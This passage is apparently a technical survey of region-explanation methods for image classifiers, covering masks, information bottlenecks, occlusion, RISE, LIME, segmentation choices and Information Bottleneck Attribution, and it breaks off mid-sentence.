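# Adaptive and fixed-grid region explanations for image classifiers: attention masks and information bottlenecks

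## What region explanations are and how masks and bottlenecks produce them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "locomotive", to a picture, usually with a probability. Most classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from the millions of numbers inside a network why it gave a picture a particular label. A region explanation gives part of the reason by showing which parts of the image the prediction depends on, either as a heatmap over the picture or as a copy of the picture with everything else blacked out. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) points out that in medical imaging it matters whether a network calls a tumour malignant because of clinically meaningful evidence or because of a spurious artefact.

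*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses a correctly classified photograph of a locomotive on a railway line to show why explanations are hard to check. If the heatmap highlights the tracks but not the engine, the map may be wrong. It may also be right, since locomotives mostly stand on tracks and a network can learn to recognise them from the tracks. There is no ground truth to compare the map against, so we have to judge it by how the method produced it, which depends first on how the method divides the photograph into regions and chooses among them.

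### The unit and the selection

The unit is the smallest piece of the image that an explanation can keep or drop. The finest unit is the pixel. A coarser unit is a square in a fixed grid. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of gigapixel images, divides every image into a 16 × 16 grid, so there are always 256 squares to score, whatever the resolution. The unit can also be a cell of a feature map inside the network. A convolutional network turns the image into progressively coarser grids of numbers, and each cell represents a patch of the image around the same position. Segments are units that follow the content of the image. An algorithm such as SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into superpixels, so an object's outline tends to fall along superpixel edges.

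Selection is separate from the choice of unit. It covers which units the explanation keeps, how many, and whether the share kept is the same for every image. The word "dynamic" is used for different aspects of selection. Formby and colleagues use it for a mask that changes from image to image, while Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, use it for the share of the image that the mask keeps. Neither use describes the unit.

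A method can adaptively select squares from a fixed grid. *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (Rammohan, Yassin and colleagues, 2026) does this to save computation rather than to provide explanations. A small network receives a shrunken copy of the image and gives each grid square a probability of being kept, and a larger network then processes only the kept squares. The number of squares kept varies between images unless the user sets a budget. When recognising one traffic sign in street panoramas, the system used 5% of the squares and came close to the accuracy of a network that processes all of them.

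P2P, the method of Vandenhirtz and Vogt, has the opposite arrangement. SLIC, a fixed algorithm with no learned components, divides each image into segments that fit its content. The system learns which segments to keep, and at prediction time it adds more until the classifier reaches a certainty the user has chosen.

The distinction matters because a selector can only choose whole units. If one square covers half a wheel and some gravel, no selector can keep that half of the wheel without the gravel. A superpixel with a misplaced border causes the same problem.

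### Masks, and what keeps them small and meaningful

A mask is an array of values, one per unit, that says how much of each unit the classifier receives. With x for the image, m for the mask and f for whatever fills the gaps (black, or random noise), the masked image is

x_masked = m · x + (1 − m) · f,

worked out pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the classifier gets the original pixel, where m is 0 it gets the filling, and where m is 0.3 it gets a blend. The network that produces the mask for an image is the selector.

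Researchers disagree about whether a mask should contain values between 0 and 1. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, allow only 0 and 1, so that no information from a dropped pixel can reach the output. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also allow only 0 and 1, because a pixel at a tenth of its brightness looks black to a person but still differs numerically from its neighbours, and a network can use those differences. Formby and colleagues want values near 0 and 1 with soft edges in between, because the edges carry graded information about boundaries.

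Sparsity is how little of the image the mask keeps. Formby and colleagues observe that a selector trained only to help the classifier will probably keep the whole image, since more pixels never hurt the prediction. The training loss therefore includes a sparsity term that grows with the amount kept. The obvious choice is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the mask values. But if the mask is continuous, the selector can lower this penalty by dimming the whole image evenly, without selecting any region.

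Boolean pixel masks also have a loophole, because a mask can be very sparse and barely reduce accuracy without explaining anything. The number of pixels kept is therefore not enough to judge a mask. Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave a classifier images with an evenly spaced pixel mask that ignores content. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mask kept 20% of the pixels and the classifier still reached 94.6% accuracy, against 95.8% on whole images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the mask kept half the pixels and the classifier reached 70.7%, against 71.2% on whole images.

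The remedy is semantic regularisation, which is any constraint or loss term that ties the mask to meaningful parts of the image. One form groups pixels into segments, which prevents a sieve because each segment must be kept or removed whole. Another compares embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network condenses images before it assigns labels. Formby and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the embedding of the masked image and that of the whole image. A third form, a segmentation prior, confines the mask to structures already marked out in the image. *SSplain* (2025), a method for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of infants born early, permits non-zero mask values only on the blood vessels of the retina. It also imposes separate requirements for sparsity, to keep only the important vessel pixels, and smoothness, to make those pixels form coherent regions.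 Smoothness alone is a weaker constraint than semantic regularisation, because a smooth region can lie anywhere in the image.

### Explaining a finished classifier or training a new one

Post hoc methods explain a network that has already been trained. *SSplain* looks for the pixels that affect such a network's decision, and Schulz and colleagues also leave the network's parameters unchanged. P2P and the systems of Formby, Zhmoginov and Rammohan instead train the selector and the classifier together, so the classifier learns to work from what the mask keeps.

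A post hoc method explains a classifier already in use, but to do so it must feed that classifier noisy or partly blank images unlike those it was trained on. Joint training removes this mismatch, but it explains a different classifier, built only for the sake of the explanation. It can also lead to label leakage, in which the shape of the mask reveals the label and the prediction no longer depends on the visible pixels. Formby and colleagues claim that joint training makes the explanation causal, since the mask acts on the image before the prediction. This is true only to the extent that the mask actually withholds the information it appears to withhold, which has to be tested for each system.

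| Work | Unit | Same units for every image? | Share kept | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* | grid square | yes | none fixed; every square gets a score | already trained |
| Schulz and colleagues | feature-map cell | yes | varies with the image | already trained |
| Zhmoginov and colleagues | pixel | yes | varies with the image | trained with the mask |
| Rammohan and colleagues | grid square | yes | varies, or follows a budget | trained with the mask |
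| Vandenhirtz and Vogt | superpixel | no | varies until the classifier is certain | trained with the mask |
| Formby and colleagues | pixel | yes | one target for all images | trained with the mask |

### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Sparsity measures the size of a region, so a patch of empty sky can score the same as a patch full of wheels and rods, which holds far more detail. A measure from information theory instead counts how much a region reveals.

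Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a classifier must tell locomotives from buses and the two are equally common. Before anyone sees the picture, the label holds 1 bit of uncertainty. A region that shows the vehicle removes all of it, and so shares 1 bit with the label. A region of sky that looks alike over trains and buses shares 0 bits. The tracks fall in between. Say that 90% of the locomotive pictures show tracks and that 10% of the bus pictures do too, because someone took them at level crossings. The general formula is

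I(Y;Z) = Σ p(y,z) · log₂ [ p(y,z) / (p(y) · p(z)) ],

where Y is the label, Z is what the region shows, and the sum runs over all combinations. The two expected combinations (locomotive with tracks, bus without) have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two unexpected ones 0.05 each. If tracks and vehicles had nothing to do with each other, all four would stand at 0.25. The sum is 2 × 0.45 × log₂ 1.8 + 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. A guess from the tracks alone is right nine times in ten and yet carries only a little over half of the information in the label.

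Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this quantity into a recipe for deciding what is relevant in a signal. Their example is speech: a transcript takes up far less information than the sound and loses nothing about the words. The recipe is to squeeze the signal X through a narrow summary Z that still says as much as possible about Y. In the form most common in work on image classifiers, the aim is to maximise

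I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z).

The first term measures how much information the summary contains about the label, and the second measures how much it contains about the image as a whole. The user sets β, the penalty for each bit in the second term.

To illustrate what β does, suppose there are four equally likely pictures, one for each combination of vehicle (locomotive or bus) and sky (clear or overcast). Identifying one of them takes 2 bits.

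| What Z shows | I(Y;Z) | I(X;Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole picture | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β |
| vehicle only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| sky only | 0 | 1 | −β |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0, the whole image scores as well as the vehicle alone, so nothing favors removing the sky. For any β between 0 and 1, the vehicle alone scores highest. Above 1, an empty summary scores highest because the penalty for each bit kept exceeds the information it adds about the label. If every locomotive stood on rails and no bus did, the ground would score exactly as well as the vehicle. The bottleneck finds a region that is sufficient to predict the label and keeps few bits, which need not be the object a person would point to.

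Real systems behave similarly. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST. The error rate rose sharply once β exceeded roughly 0.01, at the point where Z held less than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too little to distinguish ten digits. With a very small β, the network did worse on new digits than on its training set, which usually indicates overfitting. In between, at β = 0.001, the error was 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. Zhmoginov and colleagues, who apply the objective to masks, report that the results are very sensitive to β. If β is too small, the mask drifts towards keeping every pixel, and if it is too large, the mask vanishes.

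The literature uses β in two opposite senses. Tishby and colleagues minimise I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z). Because β multiplies the label term there, a large β means more detail, whereas it means less in the form given above.

For photographs nobody can compute either term exactly, since the sums would run over all possible images. Alemi and colleagues therefore work with bounds. A second network, the decoder q, predicts the label from Z. The average log-probability that q gives to the right label, plus a constant, can never exceed I(Y;Z), so better predictions push up a floor under the first term. For the second term they choose a simple reference distribution r, such as Gaussian noise, and measure how far the distribution of Z for each image lies from r. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Its average can never fall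 below I(X;Z), so reducing it lowers a ceiling. Training then minimises

−log q(y|z) + β · KL[ p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ].

The first part is the ordinary classification loss, and the second penalizes every departure from noise. This produces a region explanation only if Z keeps its spatial layout. Zhmoginov and colleagues use the masked image as Z, while Schulz and colleagues use a feature map in which noise has replaced part of the signal, cell by cell.

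### Faithfulness, localisation, insertion and deletion

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used, whether or not it looks right to people. Localisation is the overlap between the highlighted region and the object marked by human annotators. Vandenhirtz and Vogt compute it as the share of the mask that lies on the object, so a mask covering only the locomotive's chimney can score 100%. Localisation is easy to measure but also easy to misread, because a map of the tracks scores badly even if the classifier relied on the tracks. For this reason, *RISE* (2018), which proposed the two tests most common today, rejects comparison with human-drawn boxes as evidence about the true cause of a decision.

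Those tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those marked most important, and records the label's probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a faithful map produces an early rise and a large area. Both areas are scores from 0 to 1, and a good result is high for insertion and low for deletion (*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, 2023). Vandenhirtz and Vogt track the probability of the classifier's original prediction rather than the true label, because an explanation should account for the prediction even when it is wrong. Both tests use incomplete images, which can distort the predictions of a network trained on complete ones.

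A mask can localise an object well without being faithful to the classifier. Vandenhirtz and Vogt examined COMET, a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues that dims unimportant pixels instead of removing them. They tested it on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, with 30% of the image kept. 64% of COMET's mask lay on the object, against 39% for a random mask, and the classifier reached 94.1% accuracy. The explanation looked good by eye and scored well on localisation. When they inverted the mask to highlight the pixels COMET had ranked lowest, localisation fell to 24%, but accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.3%.

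Equal accuracy might only mean that the background also reveals the class, as the rails do for the locomotive, but a second result makes that less likely. On COCO-10, a set of everyday scenes in ten classes, Vandenhirtz and Vogt kept the 40% of pixels that COMET ranked highest and blacked out the rest. The classifier returned to its original prediction only about 60% of the time, so it had been using the pixels that COMET dimmed. Although Vandenhirtz and Vogt have a rival method to promote, the inversion test is simple and COMET's mask fails it.

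## Scoring grid squares and precomputed segments: occlusion, RISE and LIME

Occlusion, RISE and LIME test which parts of an image a trained classifier uses by covering some of them and recording its score. These post hoc, black-box methods need the classifier's output for many altered copies of the image, but no access to its weights or gradients. They differ in which parts they cover together and in how they turn the scores into a map.

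### Occlusion

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, trace occlusion for convolutional networks to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a square across the image and built a heatmap from the changes in the output. Take the photograph of the locomotive, at 224 × 224 pixels, and a fixed grid of 32-pixel squares. The procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the whole photograph and note the probability of "locomotive".
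2. Paint the top left square grey and run the classifier again.
3. Record the drop in probability as the importance of that square.
4. Restore the square, move on to the next one and repeat.

The grid has 7 × 7 = 49 squares, so the map takes 50 runs. The squares can also overlap. *RISE* uses a sliding window for comparison that is 64 pixels wide and moves 8 pixels at a time, giving 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all.

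Occlusion covers one region at a time, so it misses evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the image. Suppose the photograph has four parts: the front of the engine, its wheels, the sky and some trees. The classifier gives "locomotive" a probability of 0.9 if the front, the wheels or both are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Covering either the front or the wheels leaves the probability at 0.9, because the other is still visible. All four parts therefore score zero, although the prediction depends entirely on the front and the wheels.

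### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) covers many places at once, at random. For a 224-pixel image the steps are:

1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 by bilinear interpolation, which creates soft transitions between cells, and cut out a 224 × 224 piece at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, so that the zeros turn black, and record the class score.
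4. Repeat with new masks, 4,000 times for VGG16 and 8,000 times for ResNet-50, two widely used convolutional networks.
5. Average the masks, giving each one the weight of the score it produced.

In symbols, the importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ f(x · Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where N is the number of masks, f is the class score, Mᵢ(λ) is the value of mask i at that pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, here one half. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the soft edges, this is simply the mean prediction over all masks that keep the pixel.

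With the coarse grid, a good estimate needs far fewer samples, because there are only 2⁴⁹ possible masks, against 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ for masks that treat every pixel separately. The grid also avoids scattered changes to single pixels, which can move a classifier's score sharply for reasons that have little to do with the image's content.

In the four-part photograph, RISE identifies the front and the wheels, which occlusion missed. The score is 0.9 whenever either is visible, so each has a mean score of 0.9. When the sky is visible, at least one of these two parts is also visible three times out of four, so the sky's mean score is 0.7. Any irrelevant part gets roughly this score when the others are hidden at random, so only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful. The background values also fluctuate when the number of masks is limited, and *RISE* shows several failures in which noise covers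 the background.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, scores segments instead of squares. An algorithm such as SLIC first cuts the image into superpixels. SLIC assigns each pixel to a nearby cluster centre, and in the notation of Hartley and colleagues the distance between the two is

D = √[ (d_c / w_c)² + (d_s / w_s)² ],

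where d_c is the difference in colour and d_s the distance on the image. The scale w_s is the side of an average superpixel, about 13 pixels if SLIC divides a 224-pixel image into 300. A large w_c makes position count for more and pulls the superpixels towards a regular grid. With a small w_c they follow colour edges.

Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, set out the remaining steps. LIME switches random sets of segments off by painting them in a neutral colour, runs the classifier on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the results:

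g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d.

Here z_j is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 otherwise. The fit minimises the squared difference between g and the classifier's score, weighting a copy with k segments switched off by exp(−k/σ²), so copies close to the original count most. The coefficient w_j becomes the score of segment j, and every pixel in the segment gets the same value, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out.

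If we ignore the sample weights, LIME gives the front and the wheels 0.4 each in the four-part photograph, and the sky and the trees zero. RISE's background constant disappears because LIME compares the scores with and without each part. But a linear model cannot represent the fact that either part alone is enough. With b at 0.3, it predicts 1.1 when both parts are visible, while the classifier gives 0.9.

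The size of a segment also affects its score. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) analyses the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. For a classifier that is linear in the pixels, a superpixel's score is the sum of its pixels' contributions, so a large segment can outrank a small one whose individual pixels matter more.

The right number of segments has to be found by trial. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tried 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50 and found 50 the most stable. Knab and colleagues warn that many segments make LIME so unstable that two runs on the same image can give contradictory explanations. These findings are compatible because more segments require more samples. According to Hartley and colleagues, LIME typically runs the classifier 1,000 times per image, far fewer than RISE.

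### How coarse the grid is

Coarse grids also occur in methods that cover nothing. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular explanation methods, takes its map from a convolutional layer inside the network. Each channel of that layer is a small grid of activations Aᵏ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

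L = max(0, Σ αₖ Aᵏ).

The map has as many cells as the layer. With ResNet-50 and a 224-pixel image, the final layer is 7 × 7, so each cell represents a 32 × 32 pixel square, or about 2% of the image. With VGG16, the map is 14 × 14.

Vision transformers also divide the image into a grid of square patches. They turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that later layers process. With 16 × 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224-pixel image has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, each covering about 0.5% of the image.

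How well such a grid fits an object depends partly on the object's position. If a traffic sign 32 pixels wide and 32 high exactly fills one cell of the 7 × 7 grid, an explanation can show only the sign. If the same sign is 16 pixels further right and 16 further down, it covers a quarter of each of four cells. An explanation that shows the whole sign must then keep all four cells, or 4,096 pixels, three quarters of which are background. Occlusion has a further difficulty, because covering any one of the four cells leaves three quarters of the sign visible. If that is enough for the classifier to identify the sign, all four cells score close to zero.

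Finer cells reduce the wasted area but don't eliminate it. In the 14 × 14 grid, the same sign fills exactly four cells when it lines up with the grid, but it can overlap as many as nine, in which case it covers only 44% of the region.

Most software enlarges a heatmap to the size of the photograph, which hides how coarse it is. A 7 × 7 map becomes 50,176 coloured pixels, all derived from 49 values, or one for every 1,024 pixels. Suppose two neighbouring cells have the values 1.0 and 0.2. Their centres are 32 pixels apart, so bilinear interpolation lowers the value by 0.025 per pixel between them. If the colour scale changes from red to yellow at 0.6, the red area ends exactly at the border between the cells, even if the object extends 10 pixels further. Interpolation produces the smooth outline, which readers can mistake for a measurement of the object's shape.

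Better upsampling makes it harder to notice that scores were computed on a coarse grid. *CFM* (2026), a vision model that describes image patches by concepts, scores each concept per patch and then uses AnyUp, an upsampling tool, to spread the scores over individual pixels. The resulting maps have fine boundaries, but any detail smaller than a patch comes from the upsampling, since the model computed only one set of concept scores for each patch.

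RISE also interpolates, but before the classifier receives the image. It shifts its masks at random, so the cell borders fall in different places from run to run. The map therefore contains real measurements at positions between the cells of any single grid. The map is still blurred because every mask covers areas about 32 pixels wide, so two details closer together than that are mostly hidden or shown together.

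### The case for a grid, and the case against

The main attraction of a grid is that no segmentation can go wrong. Nothing in SLIC's distance formula depends on what the classifier uses. *RISE* blames superpixels for the weaker maps it gets from LIME. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the scores were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.662 | 0.142 |
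| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 |
| RISE | 0.727 | 0.108 |

These figures do not support the diagnosis. RISE used 8,000 runs per image and LIME used 1,000, and the two methods also combine the scores differently. LIME, with its superpixels, did better on both tests than the sliding window, which, like RISE, does not depend on segmentation.

A better argument concerns the scale of the segments, which someone has to choose. Hartley and colleagues' *SWAG* starts from about 300 superpixels and gives each one the average gradient of its pixels, which takes a single forward and backward pass. They also built superpixels from the gradients, so that borders separate pixels by importance to the network instead of by colour. In the deletion test, at least one version of *SWAG* beat LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM for every combination of dataset and network except dog photographs classified by ResNet-50. Hartley and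 colleagues believe LIME did well there because its superpixels matched the dog's whole head, while *SWAG* concentrated on the eyes and mouth.

Grids also let researchers compare scores across images. The square in the third row and fourth column covers the same position in every image, so a researcher can average its score over a thousand images. Superpixels don't allow this because a superpixel in one image has no counterpart in the next. The advantage is largest for images taken in a standard position, such as medical scans, and smaller for holiday photographs, where the same square shows different objects in different images.

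Grids also suit transformers because a mask that follows the patch borders removes whole tokens, while a superpixel border leaves some tokens half covered. This alignment holds at the input but weakens in deeper layers. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that arranging tokens in a grid is a step for display, and that self-attention mixes information between tokens at every layer. A token deep in the network therefore no longer represents only its own patch. They found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, most without a full account of the adaptation.

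A fixed grid fits poorly when an object, such as a traffic sign, falls on the corner of four cells. The grid can follow the sign's outline more closely only with smaller squares, which require more runs of the classifier and each have a weaker effect on its output. Precomputed segments can follow the outline from the start if the segmentation algorithm finds it, but LIME cannot correct the segmentation if the algorithm misses it. Determining which risk is worse requires experiments that change the partition and keep the scoring method the same.

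### Changing the segmentation inside LIME

Knab and colleagues ran such an experiment with four conventional segmentation algorithms (SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb and watershed) and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects and their parts. Their method, DSEG-LIME, prompts SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points, discards segments smaller than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a tree from wholes to parts and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment. In the main experiments it uses only the top level of the tree, so a whole airliner, for example, is one segment.

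They tuned the conventional algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, 21 per image on average. Each explanation consisted of up to three high-scoring segments and rested on 256 samples. For 100 ImageNet images they counted how often removing the explanation changed the prediction, and how often the explanation alone preserved it. They also removed segments from the most to the least important until the class changed, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. Results for standard LIME with SAM and with SLIC were:

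| Classifier | Removal changes prediction, SAM / SLIC | Explanation preserves prediction, SAM / SLIC | Area in stepwise removal, SAM / SLIC (lower is better) | Seconds per image, SAM / SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 / 39 | 77 / 74 | 1.12 / 0.81 | 28.5 / 16.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 / 40 | 48 / 42 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 8.0 / 2.5 |
| Vision transformer | 82 / 74 | 37 / 27 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 6.6 / 3.3 |
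| ConvNeXt | 67 / 64 | 46 / 43 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 3.6 / 1.0 |

SAM segments do better on both tests for every classifier, but the gain varies widely. In the removal test, it is 33 images out of 100 for EfficientNetB4 and 3 for ConvNeXt. Knab and colleagues suggest that classifiers with small input images benefit less, but input size cannot be the only reason, since the vision transformer takes 384-pixel images and gains only 8.

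SLIC does better than SAM under stepwise removal in three of the four rows and ties in the other. With three modified versions of LIME, SAM does better, and on EfficientNetB4 its area falls to between 0.44 and 0.50 while SLIC's stays near 0.81. The reversal is odd because the choice of LIME version hardly changes the results of the other tests. It weakens any general claim, based on this measure, that either method is better.

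The SAM explanations also cover more of the image, averaging 17% for EfficientNetB4, against 15% for SLIC and 12% for the other three algorithms. Removing more of an image is more likely to change the prediction, whatever the region contains. The two-point difference from SLIC can hardly explain the jump from 39 to 72, but it might explain a gain of 3. The study matched the number of segments but did not control how much area the explanations covered.

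Eighty-seven participants rated explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5 and clearly preferred SAM, which averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for Felzenszwalb and 3.01 for SLIC. They judged whether the region made intuitive sense for the predicted class. A cleanly outlined object makes intuitive sense whether or not the classifier used its outline.

Using SAM instead of SLIC roughly doubles or triples the computing time, although quickshift took as long as SAM on EfficientNetB4, at 28.6 seconds. A more serious drawback is that the method depends on what SAM can outline. Knab and colleagues concede that conventional segmentation may work better where finding the meaningful features takes expert knowledge.

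### Better segments or better scores

*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) had already used SAM for explanations. It treats SAM's segments as concepts and, for each image, builds a simpler model that approximates the classifier, so that scoring the segments takes little computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that such a method could explain predictions on medical images with unrelated concepts, such as cats or trains.

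Knab and colleagues compared *Explain Any Concept* with their own method, which uses SAM segments inside LIME, on 50 images classified by a ResNet. Removing the explanation changed the prediction for 38 images with *Explain Any Concept*, 27 with SAM inside LIME and 18 with SLIC inside LIME. The first two both use SAM segments, so better scoring helped at least as much here as better segmentation did. *Explain Any Concept* also needed less of the image, 11% compared with 25% for SAM inside LIME. However, it took 326.7 seconds per image, while SAM inside LIME took 8.0. It also cannot explain every type of classifier, because its stand-in for the classifier relies on the classifier's internal representations.

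### Halving rectangles or following colours

The cleanest test of a grid against content-aware regions comes from Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the score when that region joins combinations of the others. Exact values are far too expensive for thousands of pixels, so a common shortcut, Owen's approximation, works its way down a tree of regions. At the first split of the image into regions A and B, the score of A is

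½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the classifier's score when only the named regions are visible, and ∅ means that none are. If A is the front of the locomotive and B the wheels, the result is ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0 = 0.4, the same as LIME's coefficient. The method then splits the most important regions again, at a cost of two runs per split, until it has used up its budget.

SHAP, a popular software package for explanations, halves each rectangle along its longer side. *ShapBPT* builds a different tree, from the bottom up. It starts from single pixels and keeps merging the two neighbouring regions for which

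colour range² × area × √perimeter

is smallest. From the top, this tree divides the image into large areas that follow colour borders and can still be refined down to single pixels. That removes LIME's problem of being stuck with one segmentation.

The shape of the tree matters because the number of runs grows quickly with depth. Repeatedly halving a 224-pixel image takes six cuts to reach a 28-pixel square, and expanding every branch to that depth would take 2,730 runs. Both versions avoid most of these runs by splitting only where the scores are high, but a tree needs fewer cuts if the early ones already separate the object from its surroundings.

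Rashid and colleagues tested both trees in seven experiments, using the same formula and the same budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. Averaged over the experiments, the colour tree scored better on insertion, deletion and overlap with annotated objects. But on 574 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the rectangles did slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion. The colour tree's clear advantage in that experiment was in overlap with the object, which measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

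One experiment replaced the classifier with a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels, so each pixel's true importance was known. The colour tree performed best at every budget. However, the test favours partitions that follow outlines, because the formula gives weight to every pixel inside the object's outline and none to any pixel outside it. Rashid and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the test fully unbiased. A real classifier may rely on the background, such as the tracks, or on only part of the object, such as half a wheel.

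The results on transformers are more informative because they bear on the argument that grids suit tokens. On 621 images classified by Swin, a vision transformer, the colour tree beat the rectangles on every measure, including insertion and deletion. The tree's regions cut through patches, but this evidently did not do enough harm to change the result. The rectangles do not follow the patch borders exactly either, so a grid aligned with the tokens might have done better than the one tested.

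Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 people to each rank four kinds of map for four images. The colour tree came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM's blurred 7 × 7 grid in 33%, LIME's segments in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. However, Grad-CAM and LIME had similar average ranks, at 2.41 and 2.56.

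## Adding noise inside a trained network: Information Bottleneck Attribution

Unlike occlusion, RISE and LIME, some post hoc methods optimize the mask itself, using gradient descent to hide as much of a single image as possible without losing the prediction. They need the classifier's gradients, so they are not black-box methods, but they can test whole combinations of regions instead of scoring them one at a time or at random. The main design decision is how to penalize keeping a part of the image. The earliest methods penalize the area kept, while Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), the method of Schulz and colleagues, penalizes the information kept.

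### Paying for area

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set the search up as one of two games. In the deletion game, the mask must remove as little as possible and still make the class score collapse. In the preservation game, it must keep as little as possible and still hold the score up. With m for the mask, f(m) for the class score of the masked image and c for the price of area, the objectives are

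deletion: minimise c · Σ(1 − m) + f(m)

preservation: minimise c · Σm − f(m).

The two games can give different results for the same image. In the four-part photograph of the locomotive, either the front or the wheels are enough for the classifier. The deletion game therefore has to remove both, while the preservation game keeps only the smaller of the two.

Gradient descent over pixels also readily produces artefacts. One mask lowered the score for a cup by adding structured swirls along its rim. Another, meant to delete a pole, added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead. Neither result shows how the network responds to ordinary photographs. To limit such artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi blur the hidden areas, since a flat colour or noise makes sharp contrasts easier to produce. They also optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it eightfold, penalise differences between neighbouring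 values, and shift the mask by a few pixels at random during the search, which takes 300 steps per explanation.

A surprising mask can still be correct. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training pictures for that class seem to contain more spoons than jars. The method does poorly on small objects because the penalties on area and roughness favour a mask of a certain size. On photographs from COCO, the strongest point of the map lay on the right object in 37.5% of cases, compared with 27.9% for always choosing the centre of the image and 44.5% for plain occlusion.

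The penalty weight c is also a problem. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) argue that the class score, the area and the smoothness of a mask have no common unit. Different values of c give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. They fix the area in advance instead and look for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest class score. They repeat this for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image and report the smallest area at which the masked image scores as high as the whole one.

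To hold the area fixed, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportion that gives the target area. Suppose a mask has four values and should keep half the image, so the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) after sorting, and its squared differences from the target add up to 0.22. For a mask that dims everything to 0.5, they add up to 1.0. An L1 penalty would hardly distinguish the two masks, since their values sum to 1.8 and 2.0. The sorted comparison therefore penalizes dimming the whole image evenly.

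Fong and colleagues conclude that no mask smaller than the reported one would be enough. This is true only for smooth masks of the six areas they try, and only if gradient descent has found the best mask of each size, which it cannot guarantee. The search is also slow, taking 1,600 steps for each area. In the pointing test on the PASCAL VOC photographs, the method scored 88.0% with VGG16, against 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did better, at 90.4% against 88.9%.

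### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz and colleagues charge each location for the information it passes on instead of its area. They hide things with noise, and they add it to a feature map partway through the trained network rather than to the image. With R for the feature map, the next layer receives

Z = λ · R + (1 − λ) · ε,

where λ is the mask, with one value between 0 and 1 for every number in R, and ε is Gaussian noise. This is the masking formula for images, with activations in place of pixels and noise as the filling. The noise has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the activation it replaces, estimated from data, so that the later layers still receive numbers in the range they expect.

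The cost of an activation is the mutual information between R and Z. To compute it exactly, one would need P(Z), the distribution of Z over all possible images, which nobody has. Schulz and colleagues substitute Q(Z), a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ that treats every activation as independent of the others. The substitution has a known effect:

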